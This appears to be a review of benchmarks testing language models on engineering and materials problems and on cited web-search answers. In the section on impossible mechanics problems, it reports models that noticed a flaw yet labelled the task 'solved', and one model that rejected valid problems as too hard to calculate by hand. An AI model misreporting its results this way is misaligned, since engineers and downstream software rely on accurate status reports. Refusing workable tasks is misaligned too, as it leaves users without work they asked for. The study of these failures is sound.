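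Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is turning a description into mathematics rather than calculating. The averages only partly support this. On Level 2, models got 38.4% of the changed problems wrong, 31.4% when the formulas were supplied and 20.8% when the problems were rewritten as pure mathematics. More than half of the errors therefore remained without the engineering, and the same is true of Level 1. Some of these may come from faulty rewrites, but many are probably errors in the mathematics, especially by the smaller models.

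### Having a formula and applying it

More recent models have the same difficulty on harder problems. *OmniMatBench* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,171 problems, written with materials scientists, in 19 subfields from welding to gemstones. Of these, 1,910 are calculations, many with several parts. The best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.7, got 30.1% of the required values right. Models did worst in applied areas such as metallurgical engineering and composite moulding.

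After software standardised the format, each value had to match the reference exactly, whereas MatSciBench allowed an error of 5%. The human reference score was only 26.9%, so the models' low scores reflect the strict scoring and the difficulty of the problems as well as the models' limits.

Liu and colleagues also gave models formulas, retrieved text or the ability to run code. They report that failures persisted in all three settings and describe a gap between having knowledge and carrying out the solution.

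A standard exercise in materials selection illustrates how such a gap can arise. An elastic hinge is a thin strip that bends and springs back, like the one joining a flip-top lid to its bottle. If a strip of thickness t bends to a radius R, the stress at its surface is Et/(2R). To spring back, the strip must stay below its yield strength σ, so the tightest safe bend is

R = tE/(2σ)

For a strip half a millimetre thick, typical values give:

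| Material | Stiffness E | Yield strength σ | Tightest bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring steel | 200 GPa | 1,200 MPa | 42 mm |
| Polypropylene | 1.3 GPa | 30 MPa | 11 mm |

The steel is 40 times as strong, but the plastic can bend almost four times as tightly because it is much less stiff. A model could have the stress formula and both data sheets and still choose steel for its strength. Retrieving more material data would not correct that choice, because the mistake is maximising strength instead of the ratio of strength to stiffness, σ/E.

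### Predicting the result of an experiment

Research problems are difficult in a different way, because the answer may not follow from any formula. *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents 330 multiple-choice problems based on recent materials research in fields such as aerospace, semiconductors and nuclear fusion. Each describes a real study, and the model must either predict a result that the question leaves out or draw a conclusion from some of the evidence. One problem concerns how the arrangement of yarns in a material affects its strength. Specialists in each field reviewed the problems and checked that the wrong options were mistakes a competent researcher might make.

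Some of the studies came from journals, and others came from laboratories and companies, including results not yet published. In the main evaluation, models could not look anything up. A model with web access could not have found the unpublished results, but it might have found a published paper and copied its result, which would have tested its searching instead of its judgement.

The best general-purpose model, GPT-6-Astra, scored 53.7%, and 129 of the problems were not solved by any general-purpose model. Most problems have more than one correct option. Leaving out a correct option halves the credit, and including a wrong one loses all of it. Suppose a model has found two correct options and gives a third a probability p of being correct. Adding the third earns an average of p points out of one, while leaving it out earns 0.5p + (1 − p), so the model should add it only if p is above two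 thirds.

Of the wrong answers to these problems, 83% included a result that the study had not reported. Chen and colleagues conclude that models tend to endorse plausible results instead of the ones researchers observed. This risk is common in engineering too, because a material may well behave differently than theory suggests.

Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, on materials science. They continued its pre-training, giving more weight to texts that helped with problems linking different scales, such as atomic structure and the strength of a part, and then fine-tuned it. Its score rose from 36.7% to 55.4%, which is within the margin of error of GPT-6-Astra's score.

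The training that produced this gain of 18.7 points barely changed the model's score on MaScQA, an older test that uses questions from a graduate entrance examination. The original version scored 94.8% and the trained version 94.9%, so anyone judging by examination questions alone would have concluded that the training had achieved nothing. The model may have gained the 18.7 points by becoming better at weighing evidence, or by reading about closely related experiments and learning what usually happens in them. Giving the original model those texts through retrieval would help to distinguish the two explanations.

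### Textbook problems that current models solve

Current models do far better when a problem is self-contained and the method is standard. In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on exam-style problems from five branches of engineering. Experts wrote 150 templates, each a short program that generates a problem with realistic values and calculates every step of the solution. In one template, the task is to find the volume of a chemical reactor. Each model answered 15 versions of every template, without tools or retrieval.

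| Model | Average score | Templates solved in all 15 versions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9% | 72% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 31% |

Retrieval could add barely one point to the best scores. Models cannot have reached those scores by memorising answers, because the programs generate new values each time. Testing each problem only once is not enough, as GPT-5.4 mini scored almost 97% yet made at least one mistake on more than a quarter of the templates.

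Experts traced most of the wrong answers to calculation errors. Conceptual errors were less common on easy problems than on hard ones. Wrong answers from the four lowest-scoring models still contained about half of the correct intermediate values, so these models had often started correctly.

Responses with correct final answers can also contain arithmetic errors. Gull and colleagues used software to recalculate the arithmetic shown in each response. The software flagged an apparent error in 23% of Qwen3-235B's correct answers but in fewer than 1% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's. An expert reviewed 189 of these flags and confirmed that 171 were real errors. An engineer who reuses an intermediate figure from a correct solution may therefore copy a mistake.

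These scores are not directly comparable with the 30% on OmniMatBench, which includes images and specialised subfields and uses stricter matching. Even so, the two tests together suggest that current models have mastered the standard methods of an engineering degree but lack the applied knowledge of some specialisms.

### Noticing an impossible problem and reporting it solved

All these tests assume that the problem makes sense. In practice, an engineer may mistype a load or copy a faulty instrument reading, and even a careful calculation then describes something that cannot exist. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It as Solved*, tested whether models reject such problems.

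The study used 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid version and a version made physically impossible by a single changed value or assumption. One impossible version applied a load to a beam that would already have collapsed. Two independent calculation methods confirmed the answers to the valid versions and the impossibility of the others. The 14 models received no warning that a problem might be flawed, and every reply had to end with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". A reply counted as a rejection if it gave the status "cannot solve" or withheld an answer.

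| Model | Flawed problems rejected, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 |

A model that solved more valid problems did not always reject more flawed ones. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, Opus 4.8 solved 19 and GPT-5.5 solved 16, although GPT-5.5 rejected four times as many flawed problems. A high rejection rate for flawed problems is useful only if the model also accepts valid ones. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed problems but also 14 valid ones, and its stated reason each time was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

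Three recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together failed to reject 12 of 90 flawed problems. In 11 of those 12 cases, the model pointed out the flaw and solved a corrected version of the problem, but still gave the status "solved". AI raters judged whether the replies mentioned the flaw, and no human checked their judgments. Yang and Wang confirmed the corrections separately by comparing the numbers with known solutions.

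Most of the 11 involved a beam resting on a bed that can push up on it but not pull it down. In one version, the loads make the left end rise by 3.49 mm, but the problem gives a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward. GPT-6-Astra noted the contradiction and reported that it could not solve the problem. Fable 5.1 also noted it, but set the reading aside, calculated the end's rise and reported "solved". Sonnet 5 made a more basic mistake by treating the reading as proof that the end had stayed in contact with the bed.

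Retrieving more documents would not have corrected the error in Fable 5.1's reply. The problem contained everything needed to detect the contradiction, and the model had detected it. A handbook on beams could only have repeated theory that the model had applied correctly. Sonnet 5 also had the information it needed, but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Fable 5.1 correctly solved a different problem from the one in the question, so its error was not simply the kind of guessing that accuracy scores encourage.

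The status labels may be part of the cause, because "cannot solve" is an odd description of a problem that the model has corrected and solved. Yang and Wang retested four models from one provider with the label "flawed" instead, and asked them to name and explain any defect. Rejections rose significantly for three of the four, but three also solved fewer valid problems. The retest changed both the label and the instructions, so it cannot show which mattered.

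The difference between the status and the explanation matters most when software passes a model's results to another program. In five of the 11 replies, the model disclosed its correction only in the written explanation, not in the structured output that a program would read. An engineer who read the whole reply would learn that the gauge reading was wrong, but a program that read only the status and the numbers would continue the calculation.

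## Frontier models with web search: checking citations against their sources

Web search helps most when a question needs a single fact that many pages state. A leading 2025 model with search answered nearly all such questions correctly. Longer answers are harder because each of their many claims needs support. HalluHard, a benchmark that Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, requires models to cite sources, which a judge model then opens. Search halved the best system's rate of unsupported claims, to about 30%. In most of the remaining errors on research questions, the model cited a real source that did not support its claim.

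### Short factual questions

Web search can greatly raise scores on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used to study guessing. GPT-5-thinking, the version of OpenAI's August 2025 model that reasons before answering, scored 95.1% with search, according to Fan and colleagues, and 55% without it, according to Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a page of collected results. An estimated 3% of the benchmark's questions are faulty, so a score of 95.1% leaves almost no room for improvement.

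Wizwand also lists how often each model gave a wrong answer without search. The last column of the table shows the remainder, which should be abstentions.

| Model, without search | Correct | Wrong | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The two small models got about the same number of questions right, but o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Search added 40 points for GPT-5-thinking. At most 5 of those points can come from questions the model had declined to answer without search, so at least 35 came from questions it had answered wrongly.

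The gap would probably be smaller on a random sample of factual questions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, which describes Google's 1,000-question successor to the test, the original questions were chosen because they were difficult for GPT-4. This selection lowers scores without search but matters less when a model can look up the answer. Only 16% of the questions in the newer test are about science and technology, and 19% have numerical answers.

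A search could also find a public test's answer key. Google's FACTS benchmark, which lets models search the web with the Brave search engine, keeps some of its questions private, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*.

Longer answers about well-documented subjects also contain few errors. In OpenAI's tests on FActScore, 3.7% of GPT-5-thinking's claims were false with browsing disabled and 1.0% with it enabled. The older o3's error rate fell from 24.2% to 5.7% with browsing. Fan and colleagues object that tests of this kind use topics that the web covers extensively. They built HalluHard to stay difficult even for models that can search.

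### How HalluHard checks an answer

The benchmark has 950 starting questions, 250 each on law, research and medical guidelines and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools. A language model generated the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half with more than 1,000 citations and half with between 5 and 30. The medical questions draw on published guidelines, such as those from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England. Experts in each field reviewed the questions.

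Each question begins a three-turn conversation. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far. Every question outside coding comes with an instruction to cite sources where the answer relies on them.

To limit the cost, the team used 100 starting questions in each of the three subjects that require citations, and sampled five claims from each reply. That gives at most 100 × 3 × 5 = 1,500 claims per system in each subject. The hallucination rate is

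rate = unsupported claims / claims the judge could check

Taking the same number of claims from each reply stops a model from improving its score just by writing less. The rate does not count omissions, so a reply that leaves out an important exception can still get a perfect score.

The judge first extracts the claims that have a citation. For each one, it plans up to five rounds of searches and opens the most promising web pages and PDFs. An embedding model then selects the relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, and GPT-5-mini compares the claim with them. If GPT-5-mini cannot reach a verdict, a model that runs its own web searches checks the claim instead.

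Opening the source matters because search snippets often omit the sentence needed to check a claim. SAFE, an earlier checking system, reads only snippets. It rejected a claim about the effects of leptoquarks (hypothetical particles) because the snippets showed only that the cited paper was a general review. HalluHard's judge opened the review and found the passage that supported the claim.

The judge looks for two kinds of failure:

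- A reference failure means that the cited source does not exist or that the citation describes it wrongly, for example by giving the wrong year.
- A content failure means that the source does not fully support the claim. Partial support counts as a failure.

One claim in the study was that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation gave the correct title and authors, but the SimpleQA paper says that reference answers should not change over time. Checking only the title and authors would not have revealed the error.

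Coding answers rarely cite sources, so the judge reads the whole reply. It looks for commands that install non-existent packages, imports of things that do not exist, and calls to invented functions or options, such as `pandas.read_jsonl`, which the pandas data library does not have. One such error makes the whole reply count as a hallucination.

### Results with and without search

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking, unaided | GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | Claude Opus 4.5, unaided | Claude Opus 4.5, with search |
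|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search reduced the average rate by 15.6 points for GPT-5.2-thinking and by 29.8 for Opus 4.5. The largest gains were in research and medicine, where the models did worst without search. The team tested only these two models with and without search, because the judge could not open the links that Gemini's search returned and the open models had no built-in search in the interfaces it used.

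Even with the best result, a reader has many claims to check. If 30% of claims lack support and the errors are independent, the chance that five cited claims are all supported is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Errors probably cluster in certain replies, which would make fully supported replies somewhat more common than that.

More capable models also did better without search. The average rate was 85.1% for the small GPT-5-nano, 71.8% for GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2, all without extended reasoning. All the systems date from August to December 2025, so the rates should not be applied to current models.

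Models make far fewer errors on everyday questions. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of GPT-5-thinking's claims were incorrect. HalluHard's questions are much harder, and a true claim counts as unsupported if the cited source does not contain it, so its 30% figure is not an estimate of how many claims are false. A true claim with the wrong source is still a problem for an engineer who has to document where a value came from.

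### Fewer invented sources, but many misreported ones

The effect of search on each kind of failure is clearest in the research questions. The published instructions for legal claims, which resemble those for research, require the judge to record a content failure whenever the reference fails, so the content figures include most of the reference failures. The last column shows the overall failure rate minus the reference failure rate, which is the share of claims that cite a real source that does not support them.

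| System, research questions | Reference failures | Content failures | Either | Genuine source, claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 22.6% |

Search greatly reduced reference failures for both models. These failures are the easier problem, since a search result usually shows the title and address of a real page. Other evidence suggests that citing from memory is unreliable. GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong without internet access, according to a researcher quoted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*.

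With search, GPT-5.2's content failures fell by 22.2 points, and nearly all of the improvement came from better references. The share of claims that misreported a genuine source fell by only one point, from 47.2% to 46.2%.

That comparison slightly understates the benefit of search, because a model that cites more genuine sources has more opportunities to misreport them. Among claims with a correct reference, search reduced the share that the cited source did not support from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Opus 4.5.

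When the models used search, 12% of GPT-5.2's unsupported claims and 24% of Opus 4.5's had a reference failure. An engineer who only checks that each cited document exists and that the citation describes it correctly would therefore miss at least three quarters of the unsupported claims.

### Where search made no difference

Two rates in the main table got worse. Opus 4.5's rose from 25.7% to 29.0% on coding, and GPT-5.2-thinking's rose from 33.5% to 35.6% on law. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

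For Opus, the coding figures correspond to 154 faulty replies out of 600 without search and 174 with it. The difference is 3.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.6. Replies from the same conversation are also likely to share errors, which makes the result even less certain. Of the 20 additional faulty replies, 13 were about Elixir, where the rate rose from 23.3% to 32.0%, while the rate for R did not change.

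GPT-5.2-thinking, by contrast, halved its coding errors with search and improved in all four languages. Search can evidently help with code, so the result for Opus may have more to do with when Opus searched or how it used the results. Fan and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The two-point rise in GPT-5.2's legal errors with search means little, because without search the rate varied by about eight points between low, medium and high reasoning effort. It was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Reasoning lowered the rate, but the rate did not fall steadily as effort increased.

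With search, about a third of each model's legal claims were still unsupported. Strict marking may explain part of this, because every volume, page and date in a legal citation has to match. In one case, the judge rejected a reference because it could not confirm the page numbers in the law reports, but a person found the citation correct.

### PDFs, choice of sources and earlier mistakes

Fan and colleagues give two main reasons why the content failures persisted: many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models could not open PDFs from the links their searches returned. A model may then have only a title, an abstract and a few snippets, which is enough to write a correct reference but not to report a measurement from the results section.

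The second reason is the choice of sources. Claude cited many more encyclopedic pages, while GPT more often retrieved research papers. The researchers think this likely explains the difference in content failures. An encyclopedia article is easy to open and states its main points in plain sentences, so a model can more easily report it accurately.

Opus's low rate may therefore overstate its advantage for technical work. HalluHard scores an accurate report of an encyclopedia article as highly as one of the original paper. An engineer usually needs the original, because summaries of standards tend to leave out the tables.

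A model receives its own earlier replies as part of the prompt, so it can repeat its errors in long conversations. In the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns. Without search, GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references (20%) later in the research conversations, and Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%). The team did not report this count for the systems with search, but starting a new conversation after finding a false reference is an easy precaution.

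Coding showed the opposite trend. Coding conversations tended to begin with a broad request to build something and then narrow to a particular function or fault, which left less room for fabrication. Engineers may benefit similarly from asking about one requirement at a time, although the benchmark did not test this.

### How reliable the judge is

Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten research replies, which took around ten hours because they first had to understand the papers. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content decisions. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively.

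SAFE agreed with the students on 81.8% of content decisions, and a web-search judge from OpenAI agreed on 84.9%. These percentages are all consistent with a sample of 99 claims. If that was the sample size, the HalluHard judge agreed with the students on three more claims than OpenAI's did. The HalluHard judge's main advantage may be cost, since it was about a third as expensive.

Some of the disagreements were about trivial details. In one, the judge rejected a reference that gave an article's pages as 637–644 because the publisher's record shows 637–645. Other disagreements were about how closely a claim must match its source. The judge sometimes required exact terminology where a person accepted a paraphrase, and sometimes accepted a broad claim that the source did not quite make.

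Errors in both directions do not simply cancel out. Suppose the judge mislabels 12.1% of supported claims and 12.1% of unsupported ones. If the true content failure rate is r, the measured rate is

measured rate = 0.879r + 0.121(1 − r)

For Opus 4.5 on research questions, the measured 83.9% without search would then correspond to a true rate of about 95%, and the 29.5% with search to about 23%, so search would help more than reported. If the judge's errors all went in the same direction, the reported rates could instead be about 12 points too high or too low.

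In law, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with the judge 94% of the time on references and 86% on content. That person could see the judge's verdicts, which may have encouraged agreement. The paper reports no similar check for medicine or coding. The judge also belongs to the same model family as GPT-5.2, and judges can favour related models. Such a bias would have helped GPT-5.2, so it cannot explain why Opus 4.5 did better with search.

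### What the results mean for engineering questions

HalluHard contains no engineering standards or data sheets. Its research questions resemble engineering questions because the answers depend on details in specialised documents, often PDFs. But they tend to be broad, such as how survival analysis handles incomplete observations and includes explanatory variables, so a model can answer by choosing claims that are easy to support. An engineer who asks for the minimum concrete cover in a marine structure needs a particular value, and the model cannot substitute an easier claim.

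The medical questions may be a closer match, because official bodies issue clinical guidelines much as they issue standards, and the exact wording of a recommendation matters. Search reduced Opus 4.5's rate on these questions from 85.6% to 29.2%, which is encouraging for engineering rules that are free to read, such as OSHA regulations or 3GPP specifications.

The result is much weaker evidence about standards that publishers sell. A search may find only descriptions of such a standard, and the judge would have the same problem. HalluHard counts only claims that the judge can check, so an engineering version would probably leave out many citations to paid standards, and its score would mainly reflect the documents that are easiest to find.

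Coding questions are a good stand-in for scripting work, such as the commands that Nvidia's engineers write for chip design tools. Nearly all the models made their fewest errors in Python, and Fan and colleagues suggest that this may be because models hallucinate more about niche knowledge. Models could therefore make even more errors in commands for a specialised simulation program. An invented function usually causes an error as soon as someone runs the code, but an invented clause number can go unnoticed until an inspection.

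The judge also checks each claim only against the source the model cites, so a claim that accurately reports a withdrawn standard would count as fully supported.

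## When the search runs and the answer is still wrong

Fan and colleagues graded finished answers, so their results show how often search fails but not at which stage. A model with web access must first decide whether to search. It must then find a page that contains the answer, choose it over less suitable ones, read it, and weigh its content against what the model learned in training. Recent studies have measured failures at each of these stages, though mostly with questions from outside engineering.

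### Deciding whether to search

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,000 prompts from ChatGPT users and let each model decide when to search. Half of the prompts had originally triggered a search. The team then reran each model with search off on the prompts for which it had searched. A judge model rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the table shows the average factuality ratings.

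| Model | Prompts searched | With search | Same prompts, search off | Prompts not searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

Claude searched almost six times as often as GPT. Developers' instructions about when to search explain part of such differences. With the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, searched 478 times instead of 634. But GPT-5.3-chat searched only 169 times with o4-mini's instructions, so most of the difference between these two comes from the models.

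Search raised factuality by 0.5 to 0.7 points for three of the models. Claude's factuality fell by 0.12, although its answers became slightly more complete. Searching more often did not reliably improve answers overall. Across all 1,000 prompts, the figures imply an average of 3.90 for GPT and 3.95 for Grok, which searched more than five times as often.

Even with search, answers to the prompts that triggered a search scored lower than answers to the other prompts, largely because those prompts were harder for the models. With search off, answers to them scored 0.95 to 1.35 points below the rest, so the models had mostly searched when they could not answer well from memory. Search closed about half of that gap for GPT, Grok and DeepSeek.

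Search did not correct every error, partly because the models kept adding claims from memory. More than 15% of the claims in search-based answers had no support in any page the search returned. In the ChatGPT conversations, these claims had an average factuality score of 2.84, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation beside them.

The judge's ratings are rough. Its factuality score was within one point of the median score from three human raters on only 67% of 30 answers. The gains of half a point or more are probably real, but Claude's small loss could easily come from errors in the judge's ratings.

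*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search generally improved accuracy on questions that had an answer, but made models less likely to abstain on questions that had none. Average quality scores can hide this problem, which was worse in reasoning models and when the search returned irrelevant pages. If an engineer asks about a clause that does not exist, a model with search might therefore give the requirement from a neighbouring clause, when it might have abstained without search.

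### Finding a page that contains the answer

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* gives the most detailed count of search errors. Over 14 days in February 2026, six chatbots with web search each answered 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reports in six languages. They got 1,497 of the 12,600 answers wrong, and three judge models sorted these errors by cause.

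| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Search found nothing relevant or not enough | 38.8% |
| Source was on topic but gave different details | 32.7% |
| Answer was in an unusable format | 9.2% |
| Model overrode the evidence it had found | 8.2% |
| Model attached a fact to the wrong person, body or place | 4.5% |
| Model misread the right source | 3.3% |
| Model confused dates or gave outdated information | 1.8% |
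| Model dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

The first two causes account for 71.5% of the errors, while misreading the right source accounts for very few. The paper concludes that retrieval limits accuracy far more than reasoning does. Retrieval depends on the model as well as the search engine, because the model writes the queries and chooses among the results. The labels are somewhat uncertain, since all three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. For 9.4%, no two judges agreed, so a fixed order of priority decided the label.

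On the questions about US and Canadian news, the models still scored much higher with search (89% to 97%) than without it (51% to 61%). The failed searches tended to involve local events, administrative details and little-known names. Engineering has many facts of this kind, such as the load rating of a plank on one bridge.

A mistake in the question can also lead a model to a wrong answer when it searches. For 100 questions per model, the researchers made the premise false by changing one detail of a real news story, and counted "insufficient information to answer" as the correct choice. The four models tested had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions but scored 19% to 70% on these. Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78% of the false premises but chose the correct option only 46% of the time. Yang and Wang found similarly that some models identified impossible mechanics problems as flawed but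 still reported them as solved.

### Choosing between sources that look right

A model may report an on-topic source accurately and still be wrong when the source gives different details. For a question about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian, the BBC's Hindi report gave 7%, but the models found English-language maritime pages that gave 10–12%. In another case, a model answered a question about a country's total imports with a figure for crude oil alone.

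The answer key came from the BBC reports, so an answer marked wrong in this group is not necessarily false. The English pages may have been right about a different year or a different definition of a sailor. A correct figure can still mislead an engineer if it applies to different conditions. A table may correctly give a cable's current rating in free air, but that figure is dangerously high for the same cable buried in a duct.

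The sources a model can choose from also depend on its search engine. In the user conversations that Amani and colleagues collected, Reddit and YouTube dominated the results returned to ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from Claude's.

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) graded 3,996 web sources that 12 systems returned for 100 queries. A language model scored each page on eight measures, including relevance, factual accuracy, authority and freshness. GPT-5 had the best overall score, 89.1 out of 100, and the other 11 systems scored between 78.3 and 83.4. Its lead came from measures such as factual accuracy and the authority of the site and its author, not from relevance, on which it scored slightly below an ordinary Google search.

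Freshness had almost no correlation with the other measures, so authoritative pages were no more likely to be current. This matters for standards, because a standards body's official site may host several editions of the same document. The automatic scores for freshness also differed most from those of two human graders, by an average of 0.91 points on the five-point scale.

Jin and colleagues conclude that source quality strongly affects answer quality, but their evidence is thin. Nine systems answered 20 questions that required combining facts. The correlation between their overall source scores and their accuracy is 0.77, but it drops to 0.30 without GPT-5. GPT-4o had the fourth-best sources of all 12 systems but the lowest accuracy of the nine.

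The researchers also tested two DeepSeek models with two search tools, Gensee and Tavily. For the model without reasoning, switching from Tavily to Gensee raised the source score from 70.1 to 76.0. For the reasoning model, the same switch lowered it from 75.8 to 74.1. In one example, the reasoning model found that Tavily's results didn't address some of the user's requirements and searched again. A model that checks its results can apparently make up for a weaker search tool. The comparison of the tools needs independent confirmation, because one researcher works for Gensee's developer.

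### Reading past the snippet

A model can find the right page and still answer wrongly if it reads only the snippet. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed after the models were trained, including company results, chief executives, sports transfers and drug labels.

The researchers first tested GPT-5.6 Luna, a small commercial model, with its own web search. They then gave Luna and six open model configurations a fixed list of ten search results for each fact. The list always included a page with the current value, so any failure had to come after the search.

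In one test with its own search, Luna was asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It searched once, received 18 results and opened none. It answered yes, citing PayPal's website, but someone else had held the post for five months. When Luna searched, it answered 53.6% of prompts without opening a page.

Across configurations with fixed results, answers based only on snippets were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. Some of this difference comes from the models themselves rather than from whether they opened a page. Qwen3-8B, the least accurate model, also relied on snippets most often, for 76% of its searches. Luna opened pages far more often with the fixed results than with its own search, but was slightly less accurate on direct questions (91.8% with the fixed results, 93.5% with its own search).

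A smaller experiment, which isolates the effect better, had three models check 50 claims that an athlete still played for a former club. The table shows how often each model accepted these outdated claims. The totals vary because some replies were empty.

| What the model received | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| A list of search results | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
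| The athlete's current page | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma and gpt-oss-20b made almost no errors when the page was in the prompt. With search results, Gemma accepted 14 outdated claims without opening a page for any of them. Qwen did much worse with search results than unaided, when it rejected or declined to judge 49 of the 50 claims. The search snippets may have misled Qwen, since they mentioned the former club for 70% of the sports facts.

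Engineering standards are more like the drug labels, where a new clause may be deep inside a long document. The snippets contained the current wording for only 5 of the 62 drug-label facts (8%), compared with 90% of the finance facts. A model that reads only snippets will rarely see a revised clause buried in a standard.

When a model gives an outdated answer to a direct question and cites a source for the value, an engineer can usually catch the mistake by opening the cited page. The source contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 such cases. Developers can also reduce errors by having the software repeat the question after each page the model opens. This corrected 41 of 157 failures on a harder task, in which the model had to find the one outdated line in a list of facts.

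### Weighing a page against memory

Qwen3-8B accepted 8 of the 49 outdated claims even when its prompt included the correct page. To find out why models do this, Walters and colleagues studied how answers form inside three open models. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can convert its internal state after each layer into a provisional ranking of next words.

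In Qwen's failures, the new club ranked above the old one in some of the upper layers, but the old club ranked higher in the last few. The same happened in gpt-oss-20b, but in Gemma the old club ranked higher throughout. Even in the failures, the retrieved page raised the new club's score, but it lowered the old club's score much less than in successful cases.

Walters and colleagues acknowledge that this describes the failures but does not establish their cause. The prompts also stated the old club as a fact, so the page conflicted with the user's statement as well as the model's memory.

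Models can also make the opposite mistake, replacing a correct answer with a false one from a document. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, selected questions on health, economics and psychology that five leading models could reliably answer. A language model then wrote a convincing document supporting a wrong answer to each question. In most cases the models adopted the wrong answer, and only about a third of their replies mentioned the conflict. Gemini and two open models mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in the answer shown to the user. Every model was more likely to keep the correct answer when its reply mentioned the conflict.

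*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reviews earlier experiments whose results seem to conflict on whether models follow documents or memory. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept their original answer 47% of the time after a name in a passage was swapped. Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models followed fluent passages that contradicted their memory 96% of the time. The review attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. By that reasoning, models would be very likely to follow a withdrawn standard, since it is as well written as the edition that replaced it.

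A simple formula shows when search does more harm than good. Let a be the share of questions that a model answers correctly unaided, and q the share for which search supplies a correct source. Let f be the chance that the model replaces its own wrong answer with a correct one from the source, and g the chance that it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. If the model's errors and the sources' errors are independent,

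gain = q(1 − a)f − (1 − q)a × g

Suppose 80% of the sources are correct and the model adopts a source's answer 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. A model with 50% accuracy before search would gain 27 percentage points. One that starts at 90% would lose 9 points, because it has few errors to correct and many correct answers that a bad source could replace. If the second model adopted wrong answers only 30% of the time, it would gain about 2 points. To benefit from search, a strong model therefore needs better sources or a better ability to reject bad ones. The loss of accuracy in TCADGPT, which may have come from overly broad retrieval, fits this pattern.

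Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found such a loss in a small test of numerical estimates. Four models estimated population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious, with and without web search, using 25 questions from each of four datasets. Search gave the better estimate in 39.8% of the comparisons, and the overall decline was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

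| Model | Change in median error with search | p |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −53% | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No significant change | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +77% | 0.006 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +140% | 0.017 |

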